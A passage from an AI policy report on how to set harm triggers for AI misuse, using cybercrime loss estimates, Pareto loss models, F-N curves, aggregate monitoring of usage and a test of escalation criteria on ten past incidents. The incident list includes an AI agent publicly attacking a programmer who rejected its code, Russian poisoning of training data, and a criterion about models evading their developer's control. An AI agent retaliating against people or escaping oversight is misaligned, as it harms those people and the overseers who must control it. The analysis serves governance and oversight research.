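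The FBI's comparison with earlier years for people aged 60 and over has no AI figures before 2025, so it can't show a trend. The 2026 figures will allow a first comparison, but if more victims have learned to suspect AI by then, the count will rise even if criminals use AI no more than before.

Some published estimates depend entirely on this label. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put Americans' true losses to online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including a first estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, and so is the federation's figure for cryptocurrency losses. The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same number, which assumes that victims of AI fraud complain as often as other victims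 do. Its AI estimate therefore adds no independent evidence about AI. beSpacific describes the $6.3 billion as additional to the total, but the FBI's total already includes the AI complaints.

### How Lukosiute and colleagues reached $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their definition covers both attacks on computers and frauds that use the internet. Their work has not gone through formal peer review, but they publish their assumptions, so a reader can check most of the steps.

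They reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they had calculated themselves from other people's data. They preferred surveys that ask a large sample of people or firms about their losses, because these also reach victims who never complained to anyone. Their total has three parts.

The first part, about $200 billion, is what businesses and public bodies lose to criminals and spend on repairing the damage. It starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered some bad result. The worst attack cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, this gives

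0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 ≈ £568, or about $726 per business.

They then scaled the figure up:

$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion.

The factor of 3 accounts for attacks other than the worst one, and 1.43 million is the number of British businesses with employees. The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the result to the world in proportion to GDP. The final figure is rounded up to $200 billion.

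The factor of 3 is an acknowledged guess. The average affected business had about 20 attacks in the year. The result would be about $60 billion if only the worst attack had cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 had been as costly as the worst. The British government warns that scaling up its cost figures produces very wide margins of error.

The second part, also about $200 billion, is what individuals lose. It comes from a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults about six kinds of online crime, which cost the average adult $49 a year. The calculation is

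$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion.

Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 0.30 is the share of online crime against individuals that the six kinds make up, 267 million is the number of American adults, and 3.8 extends the result to the world.

The 0.30 is doubtful. Lukosiute and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024, as cryptocurrency and investment fraud grew. Dividing by 0.14 instead would raise individual losses to about $445 billion and the overall total to about $750 billion, which is still within their published range. The central figure therefore depends heavily on this one choice.

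The third part is $100 billion for defence, such as security software and staff. Market research firms estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint and counted only the half they assumed went on prevention, because they had already counted spending on repairs.

The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, victims' distress and the suffering of people trafficked to work in scam centres. These losses could be larger than the total itself.

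### How large the gap in reporting is

The $500 billion estimate is about 24 times the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. Most of the difference comes from what each figure covers, not from victims who don't report. The estimate covers the world and includes repairs and prevention, while the FBI's complaints come mainly from the United States and include few costs beyond the money lost.

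Removing those differences gives a fairer comparison. Of the $500 billion, about $100 billion is for defence and $125 billion for repairs, which leaves $275 billion in direct losses. Dividing that by 3.8 gives an American share of about $72 billion, a little over four times the $16.6 billion reported for 2024, the year most of the inputs refer to. With the 14% share for individuals, the ratio would be about eight.

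Lukosiute and colleagues also estimated a worldwide total from the FBI's data alone. They multiplied the 2024 total by 3.8 to account for the rest of the world and by 10 for unreported crime, which gives $631 billion. The factor of 10 comes from a former head of IC3, who said that only 10% to 12% of victims complained in 2016. If 90% complained, the estimate would be about $70 billion. The same calculations for 2025 give $793 billion and $88 billion. Anterola and colleagues reasonably treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound and the $500 billion as a guide to the order of magnitude.

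Other estimates are close to $500 billion but measure different things, so the agreement between the totals is weaker support than it appears. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), by the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, cites research by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. That figure covers only what scammers took, not defence or repairs, and is more than double what Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for individuals. In *What a fool I was*, the journalists Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) report estimates of upwards of $500 billion a year for scams, against $15.9 billion in reported losses.

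Estimates in the trillions deserve more suspicion. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published three models with total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The two smaller figures show what the world could lose if every attack succeeded, but don't account for how likely that is, and the $10.1 trillion model counts even a cornfield as exposed. The largest figure, about 22% of world GDP, applies losses from unusually severe attacks to whole industries.

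### What AI added

Even a perfect figure for cybercrime wouldn't show the counterfactual uplift, because nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred without AI. A fraud that used AI might have caused the same loss without it, caused a smaller loss, or not happened at all.

In the invented trade, thieves take $2 billion in 400,000 thefts with AI's help. Suppose that without it they would have committed 300,000 thefts of $4,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. The uplift is then $800 million. If police labelled all 400,000 thefts "AI-related", they would be correct, but the $2 billion they reported would be two and a half times the harm that AI added.

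Yearly totals are too imprecise to reveal uplift. If AI increased worldwide cybercrime losses by 20%, it would add $100 billion to the estimated $500 billion, but the range around that estimate is $900 billion wide. Banks and security firms also use AI, so a model could help thieves considerably in a year when total losses fell. A trigger that required statistical proof of uplift from such totals would probably never be met.

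Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more specific signs:

- AI-generated code in samples of malicious software;
- discussion of AI tools on criminals' forums;
- changes in the number of workers that fraud operations employ;
- regular tests of what models can do at each stage of typical attacks.

The code and the forums show that criminals have adopted AI, but it may only save them time. Changes in employment are more informative. If a scam centre dismissed half its writers and stole the same amount, AI would have cut its costs but not yet increased the theft. If it kept its writers and stole twice as much, uplift from AI would be a likely explanation, though a new source of victims' phone numbers could have the same effect.

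Comparisons could help researchers estimate what would have happened without AI. For example, voice cloning might become convincing in one language a year before another. If losses to fake calls from relatives then rose only among speakers of the first language, AI would be the most likely cause. Researchers could also track losses after a developer closed a large group of criminal accounts. If the criminals moved to another company's model and carried on, the uplift from the first developer's model was small, even if the uplift from AI as a whole was large. A drafter has to decide which of these two uplifts the trigger should measure.

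Controlled experiments can answer the narrower question of how often a message deceives its reader. Researchers could give some volunteers messages written by people and others messages written by a model, and compare how many in each group were deceived. This would not measure how many more messages criminals would send once writing them cost almost nothing.

So far, researchers have done more to define the problem than to solve it. Gomez and colleagues assessed ten incidents against criteria that included whether AI had caused the harm. For the deepfakes and for psychological harm to chatbot users, they found it impossible to tell whether a single interaction would have led to harm without the AI. They could judge severity only by grouping many interactions. Anterola and colleagues separate existing harm from added harm in their expected-harm model, but use their own illustrative assumptions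 for the AI side. Lukosiute and colleagues leave the uplift to future research.

In the meantime, Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists. The panel would regularly review the evidence on a representative set of crimes and judge whether AI had increased the harm from each by a stated amount, such as 20%. Its judgment would still be an opinion, but other people could examine the reasons for it, which they can't do with a raw total of losses.

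### Patterns across many conversations

Developers can see what people ask their models to do, but having staff read millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, avoids most of this by analysing usage in aggregate.

In Clio, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out details that could identify the user. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards small groups to protect people's privacy. Without reading the conversations, analysts can see that many of them concern a certain subject.

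Examining conversations together can reveal misuse that looks harmless one conversation at a time. In one early case, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Individually, the conversations looked like requests for help with a web page and didn't break the company's rules, but the pattern across the accounts did.

Aggregate analysis can also produce rates, which are more useful for a trigger than a list of cases. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, a share that rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A developer could measure suspected fraud in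 the same way. Outsiders couldn't simply add these two results together, because the companies define the harm differently.

A rate of suspected fraud would still depend on the model's guess about each user's intent, since a novelist and a swindler may ask for the same love letter. A rule that discards small groups may also discard a small gang. Anthropic can tell from its own records that 10,000 people asked for such letters, but it would need records from banks or victims to learn how many of the letters led to theft.

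## Estimate how much of the harm lies below the trigger

Besides estimating how much damage misuse does each year, a drafter needs to know how much of it comes from incidents too small to meet the trigger. The larger that share, the more of the harm a $1 billion single-incident rule leaves to other rules. The rule covers most of the harm only if a few enormous attacks cause most of it.

### Attempts, success and harm per success

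For one type of attack, let N be the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm per success. There will be about N × P successes, so the expected harm is N × P × h. Where there are several types, the total is the sum

E = N₁P₁h₁ + N₂P₂h₂ + N₃P₃h₃ + …

Suppose the thieves in the invented fraud trade make 8 million attempts a year and 5% succeed, taking $5,000 each time. That gives the same 400,000 thefts and $2 billion in losses as before. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, losses rise fourfold to $8 billion, but the average theft is still $5,000.

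A single-incident rule tests only h, the harm in each incident. The number of attempts, N, and the share that succeed, P, affect whether it applies only by making a huge incident more likely. When the victims are individuals with ordinary savings, no single theft can come near $1 billion, so the rule won't apply however high N and P rise. Yet inexpensive software that writes fluently and can run nonstop is more likely to raise N and P than h.

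### A model of ten types of cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues applied this formula to cybercrime. They divided a baseline of $500 billion a year, taken from Lukosiute and colleagues, among ten types of attack. They then estimated what criminals would add if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface. The number of extra attempts below is their baseline multiplied by their assumed percentage increase.

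| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
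| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended targets | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
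| Strategic attacks on a whole country | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |

The four types that cost less than $1 million per success contribute $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion annual total, or 73%. Anterola and colleagues describe this part as phishing, email fraud and common malware, but their figure also includes ransomware against small firms. Without that ransomware, the share is 61%.

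Only attacks on infrastructure and on whole countries cause more than $1 billion in harm per success. Together they account for about $10 million of the added harm each year, or roughly one dollar in 7,000. Lowering the trigger to $100 million would raise the share above it to only 0.3%. The share would be 27% at $1 million and 61% at $100,000. In this model, setting the trigger at a somewhat smaller catastrophe would still leave most of the added harm uncovered.

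The $67.9 billion is a yearly total across many attacks, and most of it comes from events that never approach $1 billion. California's SB 53 applies its $1 billion trigger to a single incident, so Anterola and colleagues warn against concluding from the total that a model of this kind meets the trigger. They use $1 billion only as a reference point for "aggregate exposure".

### How far to trust the model

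Anterola and colleagues chose almost all of these inputs themselves, to illustrate a method. They didn't use a formal procedure for collecting expert estimates, and they gave single values without calculating how the uncertainties combine. They also chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so a larger figure in one row requires a smaller one in another. They acknowledge that the dominance of small attacks is a modelling choice, not an independent finding.

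They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. This omission matters most for small attacks, where they believe defensive AI is most mature, though they haven't measured this. The table shows how their total changes with this and other assumptions. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Assumption | Added harm a year | Share from the four smallest types |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 73% |
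| Baseline of $100 billion instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion | 73% |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 73% |
| Defensive AI prevents 25% of the harm from the four smallest types | $55.5 billion | 67% |
| Defensive AI prevents 50% | $43.1 billion | 58% |
| Defensive AI prevents 75% | $30.7 billion | 40% |
| Defensive AI prevents all of it | $18.25 billion | 0% |
| A model that completes the 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, not 6 | $55.9 billion | 89% |
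| A model that never completes it | $49.9 billion | Over 99% |

Even if defenders stopped all the small attacks, nearly all the remaining harm would come from attacks on large firms, which average $4 million each, or 0.4% of the $1 billion figure. Better defence would therefore greatly reduce the total harm but hardly change the conclusion about a single-incident rule.

In the last row, a model that fails the simulated attack every time would still add almost $50 billion, because phishing doesn't require the ability to take over a company's network. A capability threshold set at that ability would miss this harm too. But this estimate assumes that the weaker model is just as useful for phishing, which Anterola and colleagues did not test.

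Some of their choices probably make the total too low. They count only the harm from extra phishing attempts. If the criminals behind the existing 80 million attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, that would add $16 billion. A criminal could also use autonomous agents to launch far more attacks than a person could.

Other choices may make it too high. The 60% success rate against large firms comes from the simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues also estimated this rate stage by stage and got 8.4%, but they don't resolve the difference. The lower rate would cut the harm from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, so small attacks would account for an even larger share of the harm.

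The share of harm above $1 billion depends most on the assumption that AI hardly helps with the largest attacks. In the model, existing attempts at these attacks succeed 10% of the time, but the extra attempts due to AI almost always fail, because Anterola and colleagues expect AI to attract less skilled people to very hard targets. They were judging an AI model released in April 2026, months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. If AI instead led to 20% more attempts at the largest attacks, the same increase as for phishing, and these succeeded as often as existing ones, they would add $6 billion a year, or about 8% of the new total. Most of the added harm would still come from attacks below $1 billion, but the part above would no longer be negligible.

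How people get access to the model matters more than any of these changes. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the added harm would double to $135.8 billion if the developer published the weights. It would fall to $39.3 billion with filters on a public service, and to $0.32 billion if the developer served only customers whose identity it had checked, because ordinary criminals would rarely pass the checks. These reductions are also guesses, which Anterola and colleagues call targets for an audit. But if they are even roughly right, a catastrophic trigger that led a developer to check its customers could also prevent a great deal of small crime, even though it wasn't written for that purpose.

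### Why averages hide the largest losses

The model assigns the same cost to every successful attack of a given type. But an average of $4 million might come from thousands of ransomware attacks that cost very little and one that costs billions, so the share of harm above the trigger depends on how losses are spread around the average.

A common way to describe such uneven losses is the Pareto distribution, which researchers also use for incomes and city sizes. It has two parameters, the smallest loss m and an exponent a. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is

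(m/x)^a.

The higher the exponent, the rarer the very large losses. If a is above 1, the share of the total that comes from losses above a trigger T follows in three steps:

1. The average loss is a × m/(a − 1).
2. A fraction (m/T)^a of all losses exceed T. Those losses follow the same pattern with T as their minimum, so their average is a × T/(a − 1).
3. Multiplying that fraction by that average, and dividing by the average of all losses, gives a share of (m/T)^(a − 1).

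With a minimum loss of $10,000 and a trigger of $1 billion, m/T is 1 in 100,000.

| Exponent a | Average loss | Incidents above $1 billion | Share of total loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | 1 in 32 million | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| 1.1 | $110,000 | 1 in 316,000 | 32% |
| 1.05 | $210,000 | 1 in 178,000 | 56% |

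A small change in the exponent can change whether most of the loss lies below the trigger. With a $1 billion trigger, 90% of the loss lies below it at an exponent of 1.2, but less than half does at 1.05. Changing the trigger has less effect. At an exponent of 1.2, lowering the trigger to $10 million still leaves 75% of the loss below it, and a drafter who wanted to cover half the loss would have to set it at $320,000.

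The table also shows why the absence of billion-dollar incidents in past records is weak evidence that most of the harm lies below the trigger. At an exponent of 1.05, a database of 61,000 losses would have about a 70% chance of containing none above $1 billion. An analyst who added up the recorded losses would then conclude that all the harm lay below the trigger, although most of the expected loss lay above it.

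If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula fails because the average is infinite. Real losses are finite, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that models with an infinite average often fit them better than models with a finite one. In practice, the average of past losses may never stabilize, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to change it.

An analyst can restore a finite average by assuming a maximum loss, but Chen and Wang warn that this can give varying or misleading results. For an exponent of 0.65 and the same $10,000 minimum, the share of loss above $1 billion depends largely on the assumed maximum, which nobody has observed. The share is 56% if no attack can cost more than $10 billion, 80% if the maximum is $100 billion, and 91% if it is $1 trillion.

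### Measured exponents for cyber losses

Most published exponents for companies' cyber losses are in this difficult range. Chen and Wang cite two studies by Eling and co-authors that put them between 0.6 and 0.7, and an estimate of 0.65 for frauds detected inside firms.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) found even lower values. It used records from Advisen, a company that collects reports of cyber incidents from the press, regulators and other sources. For 2008 to 2020, the typical estimate was below 0.5 across types of incident and industries. Losses were similarly uneven among 179 cases of phishing and similar deception, where the median was $550,000 and the average was $8.9 million.

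On these exponents, most of the expected loss could lie above a $1 billion trigger, but the exponents may be unreliable. Of the more than 132,000 incidents in Advisen's data, only 3,792, fewer than 3%, had both a loss figure and the company details that Malavasi and colleagues needed. If large losses are more likely to have a published figure, the data will make them look more common than they are. The method also relies on the largest losses in a sample, often the top 1% to 5%, which for the phishing cases means nine losses at most. Malavasi and colleagues summarised estimates from a range of cut-offs, which makes the result less dependent on any one cut-off but doesn't add any large losses to the sample.

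The pattern of losses is very different for small victims. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses complaints made to the French police between July 2015 and April 2019, most of them about fraud. Among 60,985 complaints with a stated loss, the median was €522 and the average €3,477. The largest was €8.07 million, less than 1% of the amount in SB 53, so all of the recorded loss fell below that threshold.

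These findings are compatible because they concern different victims. A pensioner can't lose more than she owns or can borrow, but an attack on a large company can stop its factories and expose millions of customers. A drafter should estimate the share of harm below the trigger separately for each type of misuse. Almost all the harm from voice-cloning fraud against individuals falls below a $1 billion single-incident trigger, while most of the expected loss from attacks on company networks may fall above it.

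Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that individuals and organisations each lose about $200 billion a year, which allows a rough combined answer. If no individual's loss can reach $1 billion, at least half of the $400 billion total lies below the trigger, whatever the exponent for companies. If organisations' losses have an exponent of 1.2 and a $10,000 minimum, about 95% of the total would lie below it. With an exponent of 0.65 and a $100 billion maximum, about 60% would.

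Even the 60% could be too high. The British survey behind the estimate for organisations would very probably miss the rarest and most expensive attacks. A court might also treat one breach that harms a million people as a single incident. All of these exponents predate criminals' access to capable chatbots, so the harm that AI adds may be distributed differently from earlier harm, for example if AI helps with millions of frauds but few attacks on power grids.

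### Limiting small and large accidents together

Safety regulators in other industries can limit both frequent small accidents and rare large ones with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. Each point on the curve gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Both F and N are plotted on logarithmic scales. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this and similar tools from nuclear power, aviation and shipping.

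Some regulators set two risk thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable. Between them, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

The slope of a line shows how much extra weight the regulator gives to large accidents. With a slope of 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a slope of 2, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. Its limits are a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred, and 1 in a billion for a thousand.

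A drafter could draw a similar line in dollars. Suppose it allows an incident of $1 billion or more only once in 100 years.

- With a slope of 1, it allows 2,000 incidents a year of $5,000 or more. The invented fraud trade, with 400,000 thefts, exceeds this 200 times over.
- With a slope of 2, it allows 400 million such incidents a year. The trade could grow a thousandfold and still comply.

A steeper slope therefore doesn't always make a rule stricter. If the drafter fixes the line at the catastrophic end, extra aversion to catastrophes makes the rule allow more small thefts. If she fixes it at 2,000 thefts a year, a slope of 2 would allow a $1 billion incident only once in 20 million years, a rate no developer could demonstrate. She should check both ends of the line before adopting it.

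F-N curves still measure each accident separately, so someone has to decide what counts as one. Many regulators therefore add a limit on individual risk, the chance that any one person is killed in a year. The limit is often 1 in a million. An equivalent for fraud would be the chance that any one adult is defrauded in a year. If all 400,000 victims were among America's 267 million adults, that chance would be about 1 in 670. This measure needs no definition of an incident, and it is the same whether one gang or a thousand committed the fraud. Regulators would have to choose an acceptable level for fraud, since limits on deaths don't show how much fraud to accept.

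They won't find an agreed level for large accidents either. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

### Using risk estimates to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies first decide how much risk they will accept, stated as a likelihood and an amount of harm. A company might say that its system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend that the company then use this limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

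This indirect approach is still linked to harm but relies on tests, which are more dependable than risk estimates. A company also has an incentive to estimate low if a high estimate would stop a release. The cyber model's baseline alone, for example, has a tenfold range of uncertainty, so a company could choose a figure from the low end without saying anything false. Outsiders would find a fixed test's result harder to dispute.

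The approach can cover incremental misuse if the company states its limit as a yearly total. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period may suit AI companies, but they think risk thresholds are especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and no developer further down the chain could be held accountable. A company that followed this advice closely would probably leave fraud out.

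They also point out that a limit means little until the company says which risks count toward it. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If an AI company set separate limits for phishing, voice fraud and ransomware without making each one stricter, the total harm it allowed would grow with every new category.

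### How much extra weight catastrophes deserve

Defenders of catastrophic triggers can accept that most expected loss comes from small incidents and still want to concentrate on the largest ones. A million thefts of $5,000 add as much to expected loss as one $5 billion disaster, but there are two reasons to think they aren't equally bad.

One consideration is irreversibility, the main reason the companies themselves give for a high bar. Koessler and colleagues also think it prudent to have a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

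The other is correlated failure, in which many things go wrong at the same time for the same reason. The invented trade costs about $2 billion a year. A 1-in-250 yearly chance of a $500 billion attack on the payment system has the same expected cost. Banks can budget for the thefts because losses spread over 400,000 unrelated victims vary little from year to year. They can't budget for the attack in the same way, because every bank would need help at once and the institutions that normally provide it might have failed too. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, limit their exposure to extreme losses for a similar reason, but the public can't. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* explains that reinsurers offer only limited cover if the exponent is 1 or less.

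Both reasons justify counting a dollar of catastrophic loss as more than one dollar. The harder question is how much more. For the harm above $1 billion to count as much as all the harm below it, each dollar above the line would have to count as:

- about 7,000 dollars, using the harm that AI adds in Anterola and colleagues' central estimate;
- about 16 dollars, using their baseline without AI;
- 9 dollars, for Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.2;
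- less than one dollar, for an exponent of 1.05.

A weight of 9 or 16 is easy to defend when the harm is irreversible, but a weight of 7,000 is much harder to defend when the only harm is financial. Someone who expects AI to help with the largest attacks, however, would reject the estimate that makes such a high weight necessary. Much of the disagreement about high triggers could therefore be about the facts of large attacks rather than about how much people fear them.

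Harm below the trigger still counts, however heavily we weight the harm above it. A single-incident rule gives the harm below the trigger no weight, which is reasonable only if other rules deal with it.

Many small crimes can also happen at once. If someone publishes a way around a popular model's safeguards, thousands of unconnected thieves can use it on the same day. Small crimes can also lead to large ones. Anterola and colleagues add up their ten types as if they were separate, but note that criminals can use stolen passwords to begin a ransomware attack on a large company. A developer that prevented the password thefts would also make such an attack less likely.

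## Test the trigger on incidents that have happened

Estimates of total harm depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. A drafter can also test a trigger against past incidents by asking whether the duty would have taken effect, and how early.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests its criteria on past incidents. They cover when a country that learns of an AI incident should involve other countries. This is a narrower question than most drafters face, but the method works for any trigger. The paper also compares each criterion with SB 53 and the EU rules.

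### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Cause: did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. Scope: does the framework cover this kind of incident? The test left out military uses.
3. Immediate danger: did a model give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal the weights of a dangerous model, or did a system evade its developer's control? Any of these is enough, whatever the harm so far.
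4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up their harm and treats them as one.
5. Severity: has the harm reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) in any of ten categories?
6. Spread: has the harm crossed borders, or must another country help contain it?
7. Irreversibility: is there permanent damage with consequences for other countries?
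8. Near miss: did the incident almost cause severe harm, through a weakness that other systems may share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, sends other countries an alert or discards the case. The results for the ten incidents were as follows.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Anthropic's Claude | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Escalate | Harm across borders |
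| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Influence campaign paid for by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Russian-linked poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Warning of worse to come |
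| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Out of scope |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | AI not a cause |

That makes five escalations, two alerts and three discards. Gomez and colleagues then changed some facts in each case to see what would alter the result. At Moltbook, security researchers needed less than three minutes to reach about 1.5 million access tokens, and the company fixed the flaw within hours. If thieves had used the tokens to move money, the case would have escalated. The ricin plot would have escalated at once if investigators had confirmed that a model helped make the poison. Indian investigators and OpenAI hold the evidence that could settle this, so an assessor elsewhere might never see it.

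Before the shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but hadn't alerted the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because ChatGPT was a place where someone might have noticed the danger, not a cause of it. British Columbia has nevertheless sued OpenAI for failing to report the activity, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

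### Four ways to miss an incident

The longer report traces incidents that existing rules miss to three design patterns. Gomez and colleagues distinguish a fourth in their workshop paper.

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer can see that someone has copied a model's weights, but not what the thief does with them afterwards. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, which the developer may never learn about.
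- **Judging each incident alone.** Harm that appears only in a pattern stays below the threshold every time. This is the single-incident rule.
- **Using legal terms as tests.** One kind of serious incident in the EU is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. To apply this, an engineer would need a list of those obligations, a view of what breaches each one, and a sign of the breach that she could find in her company's data.
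- **Treating a lasting condition as an event.** Psychological harm among chatbot users has no clear start or end. If its existence is the trigger, the alarm never stops. If it isn't, nobody has to react when the harm gets worse.

The single-incident rule and the failure to recognise lasting conditions matter most for incremental misuse. Waiting for confirmed harm is a different problem for fraud than for weapons, because the thefts are already happening but the banks have the confirmation, and the developer sees only the letters its model wrote.

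A trigger also depends on definitions and data, so better wording alone won't fix these faults. Suppose a law required action after 1,000 related frauds in a month. Someone would have to define "fraud" and "related", then collect records from banks and several developers. Gomez and colleagues found that a single developer can reliably spot only incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model or the same faulty component. Recognising similar behaviour across different companies' models would require a central body with access to all their reports.

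For most kinds of incident, nearly all the early signs are visible only to developers, who also have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. It is a good argument, but a duty to report helps only if developers can tell which events to report. If a legislature imposed the duty before defining those events, each company would report a different count.

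### Conflicting scores for the Grok images

The severity scale handled the Grok images badly, and the longer report gives conflicting accounts of the result. In the discussion, a single image might score 2 or 3, while millions together score 4 to 5. In the description of the test, the images do not reach Level 4 in any category, and the summary of results gives their combined score as 3. According to one passage, the severity criterion caught the case, but according to another, the case was escalated because of spread across borders.

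The test itself gives a score of 3. The higher figure is best understood as a judgement of how serious the images were, which the scale did not reproduce. The accounts of psychological harm also conflict. The description of the test puts it at Level 3, but the summary of results puts it at Level 4 because of deaths and hospital admissions.

There are two reasons why the scale scored the images so low. One is that it takes the worst category and ignores the rest. If s₁, s₂, … s₁₀ are the levels in the ten categories, an incident passes only when

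max(s₁, s₂, … s₁₀) ≥ 4.

The images caused harm in several categories, including privacy and civil rights, but the maximum of three or four scores of 3 is still 3. The other reason is that the Level 4 descriptions refer to tangible outcomes. The scale has no unit for distress or loss of dignity, so ten times as many images might not raise the score.

A rule for combining incidents therefore has no effect if the scale can't account for their total. The assessors combined the Grok images into one incident, as the pattern criterion requires, and it still fell short of the threshold.

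Adding up the levels would be a poor repair because they only rank harms by severity. Ten negligible harms, scoring 1 each, would total 10 and outrank a catastrophe in one category, which scores 5. A drafter could instead give each level a number of victims, or state that Level 3 in three categories counts as Level 4.

The scale could also account for the victims' age, since it currently treats harm to a child like harm to an adult. AI Forensics, a research group, found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. If harm to children raised the score by one level, the images would have reached Level 4. Gomez and colleagues recommend some adjustment of this kind, and point out that developers already try to identify young or distressed users for other purposes.

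These repairs matter more in a national law than in an international framework. The image case escalated because its victims lived in many countries. If the victims and the harm had all been in one country, the assessors would probably have discarded the case. That may be right for deciding whether to involve other governments, but a state that copied the scale into its own law would have missed the incident.

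### What ten incidents can't show

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different types of risk, so the five escalations can't be used to estimate how often the criteria work. One incident, the poisoning of training data, is also part of another, the Russian influence campaign, so there are arguably only nine separate cases. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. They recommend repeating the exercise with people from several kinds of organisation.

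None of the ten incidents is an ordinary fraud, so they don't test for the opposite error, escalating a case that doesn't warrant it. Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to take $5,000 from a victim in France and another $5,000 from a victim in Germany. The harm isn't severe, but the assessor must still escalate the case because it meets the rule's test for spread, which is confirmed harm in two or more countries.

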